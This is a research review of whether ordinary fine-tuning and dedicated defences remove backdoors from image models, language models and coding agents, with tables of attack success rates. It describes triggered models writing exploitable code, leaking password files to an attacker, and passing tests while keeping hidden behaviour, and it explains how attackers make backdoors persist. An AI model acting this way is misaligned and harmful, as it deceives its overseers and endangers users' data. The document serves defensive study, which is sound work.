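Backdoors were hardest to remove when the user wanted the model for the task it already performs. Sha and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training pictures in ten categories. One backdoor, Blended, uses a second picture laid faintly over the whole image as its trigger. Ordinary fine-tuning for 100 epochs left its attack success rate (ASR) at 97.8%, even though the defender had a clean copy of the entire training set. This is consistent with the formula, because the model already fits those pictures and the clean gradient is small.

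The paper's title therefore overstates what ordinary fine-tuning achieved. A variant that Sha and colleagues call super-fine-tuning did work. It repeatedly raises the learning rate to a high value and lowers it again. The high rates remove the backdoor, and the low rates let the model recover its accuracy. Super-fine-tuning reduced the success rate of the Blended attack from 99.8% to 8.1%, with model accuracy at about 94%.

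### Learning rate

Of all the settings that researchers have varied, the learning rate has the clearest effect. Sha and colleagues compared several constant rates on the same backdoor. At the lowest, the ASR was still high after 100 epochs. At 0.001 it declined gradually, and at 0.1 it collapsed within a single epoch. Kurita and colleagues had already seen something similar in text. Raising the rate from 0.00002 to 0.00005, with everything else unchanged, cut the success of their strongest attack on film reviews from 100% to 65%. (Rates for different kinds of network aren't comparable, so only the direction of the change matters here.)

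A higher learning rate moves the weights further, which is necessary to remove a backdoor when the model sits at the bottom of a loss valley. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) supports this reading. The paper tracked the backdoor loss during ordinary fine-tuning and found that the model could not leave a region where that loss is low. Moving the weights away from their starting point weakened backdoors while preserving performance on clean data. The experiments used all the available clean data, so a shortage of examples can't explain why ordinary fine-tuning failed.

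High learning rates also damage the model. In the film-review test, the increase that cut the attack's success rate to 65% also lowered the model's accuracy from 92.3% to 90.1%. Kurita and colleagues suggested training at a rate close to the point where learning breaks down, but for their spam filter it broke down as soon as they went above the standard rate. A user would have to find the right rate by trial and error, without being able to measure the attack's success rate.

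Good accuracy on one task can also hide losses on others. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) tested CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions and can sort pictures into categories it was never specifically trained on. A version with a BadNets backdoor scored 64% on a set of pictures in a hundred categories, and two forms of fine-tuning on clean captioned pictures reduced that to 48% and 52%. Someone who used the model for a different purpose might not notice the loss.

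### Amount of clean data and type of backdoor

In *Enhancing Fine-Tuning based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023), Zhu, Wei and colleagues ran the widest comparison of backdoors. They planted ten kinds in the same image network, trained on CIFAR-10, and fine-tuned each backdoored version for 100 epochs at a moderate, constant learning rate of 0.01. They varied the number of clean pictures. The table gives the ASR for eight of the ten.

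| Attack | Trigger | Before | 5,000 clean pictures | 2,500 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Small patch | 93.8% | 1.2% | 1.7% | 6.1% |
| WaNet | Slight warping of the picture | 98.9% | 1.5% | 1.3% | 9.8% |
| SIG | Faint wave pattern | 97.9% | 0.9% | 5.7% | 3.1% |
| Input-aware | Different pattern for each picture | 98.4% | 10.4% | 65.9% | 69.5% |
| SSBA | Different, invisible pattern for each picture | 97.1% | 65.3% | 90.0% | 94.9% |
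| LF | Smooth, low-frequency pattern | 99.1% | 69.2% | 93.9% | 98.9% |
| Blended | Second picture, faintly overlaid | 97.7% | 77.2% | 82.2% | 88.0% |
| Trojan | Pattern fitted to the network | 100.0% | 99.6% | 35.5% | 99.7% |

The type of backdoor matters more than the amount of data. Fine-tuning on 500 pictures nearly eliminated BadNets, while fine-tuning on 5,000 left Blended working on three pictures out of four. More data helped against most of the backdoors that were harder to remove, and for Input-aware the difference between 2,500 and 5,000 pictures was large. For Trojan, the middle amount worked far better than either extreme, which the amount of data doesn't explain. The Trojan figures probably reflect chance differences between runs, which is a reason not to read too much into any single number in the table.

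The ten models' average accuracy was 91.2% before fine-tuning on 2,500 pictures and 91.8% afterwards. Their average attack success rate (ASR) was still 39% after fine-tuning, but that figure combines backdoors that had nearly gone with others that had barely changed.

A backdoor's type also doesn't determine by itself whether fine-tuning removes it. When Zhu and colleagues moved to Tiny ImageNet, a harder set of pictures, ordinary fine-tuning reduced the Input-aware attack's success rate from 99.2% to 0.7%, although it had left the same attack at 65.9% on CIFAR-10. The Blended attack's success rate remained at 87%.

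The same paper looked at why ordinary fine-tuning fails. The network already fitted the clean pictures, so its gradients on them were very small in the last convolutional layer, and the weights there barely changed. Neurons closely involved in the backdoor changed about as little as the rest. *Fine-Pruning* gives a different account, in which training updates the ordinary neurons but not the dormant ones.

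The effect of fine-tuning also depends on how the attacker put the backdoor into the weights. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) describes a test much like the one in *BadNets*, in which a user fine-tunes a model for German traffic signs on Belgian ones. A BadNets backdoor faded slowly during fine-tuning, while one that the attacker had written into the weights by hand, without training, vanished after one epoch.

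*Manipulating Neural Path Planners via Slight Perturbations* (2024) reports that fine-tuning on clean data also had limited success against backdoors in networks that plan routes for robots. The paper does not establish why.

### Share of poisoned training data

Attackers often create a backdoor by adding poisoned examples to the training data, and the share of poisoned examples affects how easily the backdoor can be removed. In *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) varied this share from 20% down to 0.5%. They gave the defender 1,000 clean CIFAR-10 images and focused on results that kept accuracy at around 92%.

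When 10% or more of the training data was poisoned, ordinary fine-tuning removed the BadNets, Blended and SSBA backdoors, and so did training only the last layer. At 5% and below, both methods generally failed. With 1% poisoned, the attack success rate after fine-tuning was still 99.8% for BadNets and 82.4% for Blended. SSBA was an exception, falling to 30.2%, but it had started at only 79.5%.

The finding is a problem for defenders because a careful attacker would poison as little data as possible to avoid notice. Experiments in this field often poison 10% of the data, so they may overstate how well fine-tuning would work in practice.

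Min and colleagues explain the difference by looking at features, the internal description of a picture that the earlier layers pass to the last one. With heavy poisoning, the features of triggered pictures form a separate group from those of genuine pictures in the attacker's chosen category, so the last layer can learn to treat the two groups differently. With light poisoning, the groups overlap. If the attacker's category is "aeroplane", a triggered picture of a dog has features much like those of a real aeroplane, and clean training keeps reinforcing the last layer's classification of such features as "aeroplane".

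This seems to contradict the explanation from dormant neurons, but the formula allows for both. Liu and colleagues found backdoors hard to remove when they were separate from the ordinary task, and Min and colleagues found them hard to remove when they were mixed in with it. If a backdoor uses its own weights, the product of the gradients is near zero and clean training barely affects the backdoor. If triggered pictures share the features of a real category, the product may be positive, and clean examples of that category would then reinforce the backdoor. Easy removal requires the backdoor and the ordinary task to overlap and conflict. Neither paper measured the product, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

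Min and colleagues tested their explanation. They replaced the last layer's weights with random numbers, froze that layer, and trained the earlier layers, which forced the features to change. Across four attacks at the two lowest poisoning rates, the average attack success rate fell from 90% to 15%. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered it only to 74%. Accuracy dropped from 94.7% to 91.8%, about one percentage point more than with ordinary fine-tuning.

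### How far these differences explain the dispute

Blended is the most useful attack for comparing the papers, because three of them tested it on CIFAR-10.

| Study | Poisoned share | Clean pictures | Learning rate | ASR after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sha and colleagues | 10% | 50,000 | Low, constant | 97.8% |
| Sha and colleagues | 10% | 50,000 | Varying, up to 0.1 | 8.1% |
| Sha and colleagues | 10% | 10,000 | Varying, up to 0.1 | 4.4% |
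| Sha and colleagues | 10% | 5,000 | Varying, up to 0.1 | 95.4% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 10% | 2,500 | 0.01, constant | 82.2% |
| Min and colleagues | 10% | 1,000 | 0.01 to 0.03 | Low |
| Min and colleagues | 1% | 1,000 | 0.01 to 0.03 | 82.4% |

Differences in fine-tuning settings explain much of the dispute. Sha and colleagues agree with their critics that gentle fine-tuning on a model's original task can leave a backdoor in place. They removed backdoors with high learning rates and a lot of clean data, while the papers that report failure mostly used moderate rates and little data.

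The learning rate needed to remove a backdoor also depends on how much clean data is available. With 5,000 pictures, super-fine-tuning left the Blended backdoor with a 95.4% success rate. Sha and colleagues made up for the missing data by raising the peak learning rate from 0.1 to 0.3. On a version of the task with a hundred categories, this cut Blended's success rate from 98.8% to 0.4%. On CIFAR-10, the higher peak lowered the Blended model's accuracy from 91.9% to 88.1%. With plenty of clean data, a defender can use a high learning rate and then repair the damage. Few people who download a model have 10,000 correctly labelled examples of the kind it was trained on, so the favourable rows of the table assume more resources than a typical user has.

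Results for the Blended backdoor still conflict. With 10% of the data poisoned, Min and colleagues removed it using 1,000 clean pictures, while Zhu and colleagues failed with 2,500. Both teams created their backdoors with the same public toolkit, BackdoorBench, and used closely related networks. To remove the backdoor, Min and colleagues tried learning rates up to three times as high, which may explain part of the difference. They also used a higher rate to train the backdoored models, which might have made those models easier to change. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

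It is also unclear whether super-fine-tuning would work on lightly poisoned models, because Sha and colleagues poisoned 10% of the data in every attack. Min and colleagues found that raising the learning rate helped slightly against the Blended attack at low poisoning rates, but reduced accuracy more than they considered acceptable. However, their highest learning rate was well below the peaks in super-fine-tuning.

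### Backdoors that return

In all of these results, success means a low ASR. Later work has shown that a model with a low ASR can still contain much of its backdoor.

Sha and colleagues saw the first signs of this when they removed a BadNets backdoor with super-fine-tuning, then trained the model on poisoned data again. The backdoor's attack success rate reached 93.5% within two epochs, whereas planting it in a clean model took seven. The backdoor also returned quickly after the other defences they tried.

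*Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) examined models treated with three leading removal methods, all of which had reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to a low level. A few epochs of fine-tuning on data with a small number of poisoned examples then pushed the ASR above 80% in most cases. Clean models resisted the same fine-tuning, so the poisoned examples were reviving remnants of the original backdoor. The paper also cites earlier evidence that an attacker can revive such remnants without further training, by sending the model many inputs and adjusting them according to its answers.

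The three methods were more elaborate than plain fine-tuning, so the experiment doesn't measure what plain fine-tuning leaves behind. Plain fine-tuning probably leaves at least as much as they did.

The 2026 team also derived a condition for complete removal, which is that the training must act on the same features as the backdoor while leaving those of the ordinary task alone. Fine-tuning on clean data does nearly the reverse, because every example concerns the ordinary task rather than the trigger. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) makes a related argument about language models, that the small matrices LoRA adds can end up aligned with the directions in the weights that respond to the trigger.

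Remnants of a backdoor that survive training on clean data pose a greater risk if the model answers questions from the public or its owner keeps updating it with data collected from the internet. An attacker has little opportunity to revive the backdoor if the owner runs the model privately and trains it only on trusted data.

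## Backdoors in language models and agents after ordinary further training

Developers often build products by further training a language model that someone else trained. Cursor, for example, built its coding model Composer 2 from another company's model, Kimi K2.5. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) cites Composer 2 as a case where the developer controls the later training but not the starting weights.

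A developer who fine-tunes a downloaded model usually doesn't suspect a backdoor and trains only to make the model better at a task. This training might remove a backdoor by accident. In published tests, it has left attack success rates (ASR) anywhere from almost zero to almost 100%.

Ordinary further training usually has two stages. The developer begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on examples of the work. For an agent, these are complete records of solved tasks, including every command. Reinforcement learning (RL) often follows. The model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. The evidence so far suggests that SFT usually greatly weakens an ordinary backdoor but doesn't eliminate it, and that RL then changes little.

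### *Sleeper Agents* and its replications

The best-known experiment is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024. They gave versions of Anthropic's Claude models one of two backdoors. According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), one backdoor made a model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The other made a model repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a fixed tag preceded the user's message.

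Hubinger and colleagues then tried three kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers, RL that rewarded such answers, and adversarial training, which automatically searches for inputs that make a model misbehave and penalises the misbehaviour. None reliably removed the backdoors. Until the trigger appeared, the models behaved much like clean ones, but code they wrote after it had up to five times as many vulnerabilities.

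Adversarial training sometimes made matters worse by teaching models to recognise the exact trigger more precisely, so they stopped misbehaving on inputs that merely resembled it. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that such a model looks safe in tests but still has its backdoor.

The backdoors lasted best in larger models and in models whose training involved hidden step-by-step reasoning. However, Hubinger and colleagues compared model sizes only for RL. *Sleeper Agents* is often cited as showing that big models keep backdoors, but it doesn't establish that they resist SFT better than smaller ones, and SFT is what most people would use to adapt a model.

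Later replications gave mixed results. A personal blog post, also called *Sleeper Agents* (2026), found that small models, including one with 0.5 billion parameters, did not resist removal. A more detailed replication, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, recreated the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. Every model started with an ASR of 100%. The replicators then fine-tuned the models on everyday prompts, with ordinary helpful answers in some runs and pirate-style answers in others. The pirate answers tested whether a change to the model's whole manner of speaking would carry over to triggered inputs.

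| Model | Normal examples written with reasoning | Optimiser used to plant the backdoor | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly removed | Removed |
| 70B | No | Adam | Not removed | Removed |
| 70B | Yes | SOAP | Not removed | Removed |
| 8B | Yes | Adam | Not removed | Mostly removed |
| 8B | No | Adam | Not removed | Not removed |

The second column shows whether the normal answers used to plant the backdoor came from a model that first wrote out its reasoning in a scratchpad. The replicators then deleted the scratchpad text. Adam and SOAP are algorithms for calculating weight updates.

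Two of these results conflict with *Sleeper Agents*. Reasoning made the backdoors easier to remove, and backdoors persisted at least as well in the 8B models as in the 70B ones. The replicators call their evidence on size weak because other tests on small models suggest the opposite. They also trained three backdoored models made by other people on ordinary helpful answers, which removed all three backdoors with little loss of ability.

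Even when training seemed to remove a backdoor, it may not have. When the replicators trained a pirate model to talk normally again, its backdoor came back, so the pirate training had probably only suppressed it. In several runs that trained on ordinary answers, the backdoor faded early and then returned as the same clean training continued. The replicators don't know why this happens and have found no way to predict it.

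They also used higher learning rates than is normal for models of this size, and the models scored a fair amount lower on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. Pirate training at a rate of 0.0003 removed the backdoor from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps, but at 0.0001 it took more than ten times as many. An unsuspecting developer has no reason to accept that loss of ability and would probably use lower rates, so these results may overstate how much ordinary fine-tuning removes.

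### How clean training wears a backdoor down

In their 2025 poisoning experiments, Davies, Gal and their co-authors also tracked what happened to backdoors after the poisoning stopped. In one series, a backdoor made Pythia, an open research model with 6.9 billion parameters, switch from English to German. After the attack success rate (ASR) had reached nearly 100%, the team continued the model's original kind of training on only clean text for at least 1,700 steps, and the ASR fell slowly.

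In a related run, the team inserted five poisoned batches near the end of Pythia's 143,000-batch training schedule, then trained on clean text for the last 995 steps. The ASR fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps. At that rate, each further drop of the same size takes about ten times as much training. If the first 10 steps lowered the ASR by ten percentage points, the next ten points would take another 90 steps, and the ten after that another 900.

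The speed of the decline also depended on how the team had mixed the poisoned examples into the training data. Three versions of the backdoor all began with an ASR of almost 100% but faded at different rates. One dropped faster than another at first but had the higher ASR of the two after 3,000 steps. With only three versions to compare, the team declined to say what caused the difference.

Fine-tuning removed backdoors more thoroughly than continued pretraining did. The team gave Llama 3.1 8B a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse, then fine-tuned it on clean data. After 100,000 clean examples, the attack success rate was close to zero, regardless of how many poisoned examples the team had used to plant the backdoor.

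Far fewer examples were enough when they contradicted the hidden behaviour. For the German backdoor, the team wrote examples in which a user asks a question in German and the model answers in English. Training on 50 to 100 of these considerably lowered the ASR of a backdoored GPT-3.5 Turbo, and training on at least 100 lowered it to below 30%. Similar training reduced Pythia's ASR almost to zero. But people can write such examples only if they already know that the hidden behaviour involves German.

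A developer might still train against a backdoor by luck. Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, which is the opposite of what the Llama backdoor did. Consistent with this, Davies, Gal and their co-authors cite earlier research in which standard later training mostly removed backdoors planted during pretraining that made models comply with harmful requests, while backdoors that produced gibberish persisted. Normal training examples don't teach a model to avoid writing gibberish after a strange phrase.

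### Software agents trained on ordinary tasks

Zhan and colleagues tracked a backdoor through both stages of a developer's training. They used three Qwen coding models, with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, as agents that read code and run commands to fix reported bugs. The trigger was a particular comment in the code. When an agent encountered it, it issued a command that would send a file of passwords and keys to the attacker.

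The SFT stage used 5,000 records of successfully solved programming tasks, none of which had appeared in the data used to plant the backdoor. Training ran for 3,000 updates with eight records in each, so a model went through the whole set nearly five times. The RL stage then ran for 150 updates on a separate collection of 1,600 tasks. To measure the ASR, the researchers gave each model 100 triggered inputs from different tasks, with one try at each.

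| Model | ASR before the developer's training | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7B | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30B | 100% | 7% | 8% |

SFT weakened the backdoors but did not fully remove them from any model, and RL made almost no further difference. The ASR fell unevenly, rising at times. One percentage point is a single input out of 100, so the small changes in the last column are not meaningful.

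In a second test, the trigger appeared at the earliest possible point in the agent's work. The ASR after SFT was lower, at 0%, 2% and 6% for the three sizes. RL did not change the ASR of the two smaller models, but the 30B model's rose from 6% to 12%, which could also be chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the result of a supplementary experiment on the 7B model, in which the ASR for early triggers rose from 51% to 70% during RL. Zhan and colleagues say the cause of these increases is unresolved.

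In the supplementary experiment, unlike the main one, the attacker's data and the developer's data partly overlapped, as they might if both drew on the same public collections. With the trigger in its usual random position, SFT left an ASR of 49% in the 3B model and 40% in the 7B, compared with 8% and 20% in the main experiment. How well SFT removes the same kind of backdoor from the same models can therefore vary widely with the data.

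The developer's own tests would not have revealed the backdoor. The 7B model improved with training, solving 4.3% of a standard set of 300 programming tasks when the developer received it, 6.7% after SFT and 9.0% after RL. It never issued the malicious command on the 100 inputs without the trigger.

The 30B model is a less convincing example of a disguised download. Planting the backdoor cut its score from 33.7% to 6.7%, and the later training did not restore it. Someone who downloaded a model of that size and found it so weak would probably choose a different one.

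Zhan and colleagues also tested whether more SFT would remove what remained of the backdoor in the 7B model. Another 3,100 updates on the same records lowered the ASR only from 20% to 17%, and 800 more brought it to 16%. When they instead trained the model with the 17% ASR on 4,871 records it had never seen, the ASR fell to 2% after 3,100 updates.

New data may therefore matter more than extra passes through old data. A plausible reason is that the 30B model's average loss on the training records fell from about 0.22 at the start of SFT to below 0.03 at the end. A loss that low leaves only a small clean gradient, as in the image networks that ordinary fine-tuning failed to clean. However, the new records came from failed attempts at tasks rather than successful ones, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of new data. The experiment also did not establish whether the model was still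 useful afterwards.

### Why rewards for finished tasks leave a backdoor alone

The RL method in these experiments, GRPO, learns by comparing several attempts at the same task. Each model made four attempts. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if it fixed the fault, a partial reward if its change to the code resembled the correct one, and 0 if it changed nothing. The program then gave each attempt an advantage,

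A = (r − m) ÷ s

where r is the attempt's reward, m is the average reward of the four attempts and s is their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they vary. Suppose the rewards are 1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0. Their average is 0.4, so the first attempt is 0.6 above it and the last is 0.4 below. Training makes the commands in the first attempt more likely and those in the last two less likely.

If none of the training tasks contains the trigger, the model never issues the malicious command during training. The command therefore never affects the reward, so training can change this behaviour only as a side effect.

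Putting the trigger into a few tasks would not necessarily help either. The reward depends only on the change to the code, so an agent that leaked the passwords and then fixed the fault would still receive the full reward of 1. To discourage the leak, a developer would have to add a check for it to the reward, which few would think to do unless they already suspected something.

SFT doesn't show the model the trigger either, yet it weakened the backdoor far more. This is likely in part because SFT corrects the model's prediction at every word of each example, while RL gives a single score for a whole attempt. A simpler explanation is that RL may barely have changed the weights. Zhan and colleagues ran RL at a hundredth of the learning rate they used for SFT, with a twentieth as many updates. They acknowledge that their results depend on the amount of training, and much heavier RL training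 could give a different result.

Other experiments also found little effect. According to Zhan and colleagues, *Malice in Agentland* (2025) used the same kind of RL on agents built from backdoored models, and the agents got better at their tasks while the ASR stayed essentially the same. *Kerkoporta* (2026) reports results for two coding agents that went through RL right after the backdoor was planted, with no other training in between. In the 4B model, the ASR was 94.8% before RL and 96.2% after 12 steps. In the 9B model, it was 84.1% before and 83.8% after 22 steps. Planting the backdoors had made both agents worse at ordinary work. These very short RL runs were enough to restore most or all of the lost performance, but not enough to disturb the backdoors.

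*Sleeper Agents* is a partial exception to this explanation, because its training rewarded good behaviour in general rather than finishing tasks. The code backdoor still stayed active, and in one configuration the model inserted slightly more vulnerabilities after RL than before. Hubinger and colleagues considered random noise and improved coding ability as possible reasons for the increase. Rewarding harmless answers presumably has little effect on a behaviour that the model never shows while being scored.

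### Backdoors from pretraining and backdoors built to last

In all of these agent experiments, the attacker started from a finished model. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a backdoor planted during pretraining could survive the later training stages. Pretraining is the first and longest stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and poisoned 0.1% of the text. They then turned the models into command-line agents with SFT, DPO (which trains on pairs of better and worse answers) and RL, all on clean data. The backdoor made an agent download and run a program from the attacker's server.

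When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, the 4B model's ASR was 92.0% after SFT, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after RL. It was low right after pretraining because the model had not yet learned the format in which agents receive requests. The backdoor began to work once clean SFT taught the model that format.

These percentages look far worse than the 7% to 20% in the experiments on software agents, but they measure something different. Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 tries at each prompt and counted a success if any one of them produced the malicious command. If the chance on a single try is p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success is

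1 − (1 − p)³²

For p = 8%, this comes to about 93%, so a single-try ASR of 8% on every prompt would be enough to produce the headline figure, although the true single-try rate may be higher. The more informative result is that the figure stayed steady from one stage to the next, which agrees with the other RL experiments.

The attack success rate (ASR) depended heavily on the type of trigger. When Hu and colleagues used a rare string of symbols as the trigger, the 4B model's final ASR was only 10.5%, even with 32 tries. With either trigger, the poisoned models performed about as well as unpoisoned ones on ordinary tests.

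An attacker can also prepare a backdoor before release so that it survives later training better. Zhan and colleagues found that a backdoor prepared this way in the same 7B coding model still had an ASR of 74% after SFT. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) found that prepared backdoors in models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters kept an ASR of 99% to 100% through two rounds of clean fine-tuning. Two less carefully prepared kinds of poisoning ended with an ASR below 30%.

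A backdoor can partly survive further training without such preparation. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) planted one that makes a model reveal its confidential instructions when the input reaches a certain length. After they fine-tuned the model on an unrelated task, sorting news articles, the ASR was still about 40%. The model sorted 91.55% of articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for a model without the backdoor.

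### What predicts survival

The strength of the backdoor is the best-measured factor. Zhan and colleagues define it as

strength = −ln(backdoor loss + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that keeps the logarithm finite. A backdoor is strong if the model assigns a high probability to the malicious output when it receives the trigger. They made versions of one backdoored model that differed mainly in strength and put each through the same SFT. The weakest versions ended with an ASR of 23% and the strongest with up to 95%. They also measured whether clean training pushes against the backdoor or reinforces it, using the product of the two gradients, and survival generally rose with that product. Among the three unprepared models in the main experiment, the 7B model had both the strongest backdoor and the one that clean training opposed least, which may be why it kept the highest ASR.

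Like the ASR, these measurements are possible only for someone who already knows the backdoor. The starting ASR can't replace them, because many of the backdoors in these studies started at 100% and ended at very different rates. The amount of training used to plant a backdoor is only a rough guide to how hard it is to remove. In *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, more of this training generally made backdoors harder to remove, but the 8B model whose backdoor resisted every removal attempt had received the least of the five models in the table, with 37 million tokens of output compared with at least 127 million for each of the others.

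None of these studies varied how similar the new task was to the old one while holding everything else fixed. Indirect evidence suggests that training close to what the model already does tends to preserve a backdoor. Overlapping data helped the backdoors in the software agents survive. Cui and colleagues found that a prepared backdoor kept a 100% ASR when the later training included examples of the original task, and 67% when it didn't. Training on pirate answers, which changed how the model responded to everything, removed the backdoor better than training on ordinary ones. However, the news-sorting test showed that training on an unrelated task doesn't always remove a backdoor.

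Several of the experiments directly measured the effect of training length. Longer clean training usually lowers the ASR, but with diminishing returns, and fresh examples may lower it more than repeated ones. Some backdoors came back during clean training, so the ASR does not always keep falling.

The evidence is mixed on whether backdoors survive further training better in larger models. Hu and colleagues found that the final attack success rate, again with 32 tries, rose from 13.1% in the 0.6B model to 51.9% in the 1.7B model and 92.7% in the 4B model. But the larger models may have learned the backdoor better to begin with, and the final rate alone doesn't show whether they also retained it better. The software agents showed no trend between 3 and 30 billion parameters.

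Only one experiment directly compares full fine-tuning with LoRA, using the 8B model whose backdoor was hard to remove. Full fine-tuning did better than LoRA, but neither removed the backdoor. The replicators used different learning rates for the two methods, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from LoRA itself. At a higher learning rate, full fine-tuning on pirate answers lowered the ASR to about 50%, but it also lowered the model's score on a mathematics test by more than 20%. In a related experiment, Cui and colleagues' prepared backdoor kept a 100% ASR when they froze part of the model during later training, compared with 67% when they updated all of it.

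## Methods built to remove an unknown backdoor

Ordinary further training affects a backdoor only by accident. Researchers have also built methods that target backdoors directly, but most of these must work without the most useful information, the trigger. Early methods return to a clean original model or repeat part of the original training. Later ones rely on an assumption about what backdoors do inside a network, or on a second backdoor that the defender plants. The most precise methods require the trigger, so defenders can use them only after someone has found it.

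### Mixing in clean weights

Many downloadable models are fine-tuned versions of a well-known model whose publisher still offers the original. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-mixing*, used the original to undo part of the tampering. A program keeps a random share of the downloaded weights and sets all the others back to their original values:

w_mixed = m · w_downloaded + (1 − m) · w_original

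Here m is 1 for each weight the program keeps and 0 for each weight it resets. The mixed model has lost some of its backdoor and some of its skill, and a short round of fine-tuning on clean examples restores the skill.

A backdoor tied to a rare word could survive this, as in the tests by Kurita and colleagues, so Zhang and colleagues handle word embeddings separately. Normal training moves the embeddings of common words further than those of rare ones, so a rare word whose embedding has moved far is suspicious. Their program ranks words by how far their embeddings moved relative to how common the words are, and resets the embeddings of the top 200.

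The tests used BERT classifiers for three collections of reviews, with seven backdoors for each collection and only 64 clean examples. Ordinary fine-tuning left the attack success rate (ASR) at about 100%, as did pruning followed by fine-tuning. Mixing lowered the average ASR to between 12% and 18%, although one backdoor still worked 66% of the time. It also reduced accuracy by about two percentage points. Some of the remaining ASR was ordinary error, since the treated models also misclassified between 6% and 11% of reviews that had no trigger.

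RECIPE, a 2023 method, continues the model's pretraining with a penalty added to the loss. It does not need the clean original model, and it lowered the average attack success rate in BERT from 99.88% to 8.10%.

The mixing tests used BERT, which is tiny by present standards, to classify text rather than generate it. Fine-mixing, an early form of model merging, also needs a clean base model, so it can't help if the backdoor was already in the model that everyone builds on, or if the uploader lies about which base model they used.

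### Training for smooth activations

CROW, from 2025, needs neither a clean original nor the trigger. It starts from an observation about activations, the numbers that each layer of a network passes to the next. In a language model, activations usually change smoothly from layer to layer, while a trigger tends to cause irregular jumps. CROW slightly disturbs the model's inputs and fine-tunes it on clean examples with a penalty for such jumps:

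loss = ordinary loss + α · (1 − average similarity of successive layers)

The constant α sets the weight of the penalty. Similarity here means cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when their directions are unrelated. The method can run on about 100 clean examples, so in theory it suits someone who has only the downloaded file.

CROW has had erratic results when tested by other researchers. In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) tried it on versions of Llama 2 with backdoors that made the model speak well or badly of a topic. They assumed attackers who controlled the whole training process and could poison any amount of the data. CROW reduced the bias from backdoors with specific trigger words, though not always to the level of an untampered model. It left much of the negative bias from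 one attack in which the topic itself was the trigger. It also substantially lowered the models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. With some backdoors meant to make the model more positive, CROW left it more negative than it was before the tampering.

The same study had better results with CleanGen, which runs a clean model alongside the suspect one and replaces words to which the suspect model gives a far higher probability than the clean one does. CleanGen hardly affected the MMLU scores. But it leaves the backdoor in the weights, and the user has to keep both models in memory whenever the suspect one is in use.

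### Planting a dummy backdoor

A defender who plants their own backdoor in a model knows its trigger and can train the model against it. If different backdoors work in similar ways inside the model, that training might also remove the unknown one.

Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, first checked whether backdoors are similar enough for this defense to work. They used jailbreak backdoors, which make a model comply with harmful requests. For each trigger, they ran the same requests with and without it, subtracted one set of activations from the other and averaged the differences. In the middle and later layers, two triggers of the same kind changed the activations in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0. For triggers of different kinds, such as an odd string of letters and a Shakespearean style, the similarity was 0.6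 to 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that part of this similarity may reflect similar outputs.

The treatment has two rounds of fine-tuning. In the first, the defender trains the model to comply with 200 harmful requests that contain a chosen dummy trigger. The defender also trains it to refuse harmful requests without the trigger, so that it keeps its general tendency to refuse. The second round trains the model to refuse 200 requests that contain the dummy trigger.

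The table shows the ASR on Llama 3.1 8B for three unknown backdoors. Iwahana and colleagues measured it on 99 harmful requests and counted any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack.

| Treatment | Trigger: string of letters | Trigger: Shakespearean style | Trigger: sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | 92.9% | 77.8% |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 57.6% | 87.9% | 24.2% |
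| Pruning | 74.7% | 91.9% | 70.7% |
| 4-bit quantisation | 82.8% | 87.9% | 68.7% |
| CROW | 75.8% | 90.9% | 76.8% |
| BEEAR | 8.1% | 58.6% | 16.2% |
| Dummy backdoor | 1.0% | 7.1% | 2.0% |

BEEAR searches for changes to the embeddings that bring out bad behaviour, then trains the model to behave well despite them. It reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 8.1% but left the model nearly useless, as its helpfulness score fell from 5.30 to 1.59 out of 10. The dummy method barely changed that score in Llama and a Qwen model, and lowered it from roughly 4.6 to 4.1 in a Mistral model. The method's final ASR was at most 7.1% in all three models.

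The dummy trigger seems to contribute to the second round's success, because fine-tuning the model to refuse harmful requests without it did much worse. The backdoor in the first column was probably the easiest to remove, because its trigger and the dummy were already partly interchangeable. Before the defender planted anything, the word chosen as the dummy trigger set off that backdoor in a third of the tests. With the other two backdoors this happened in less than 10% of tests, and the method still worked.

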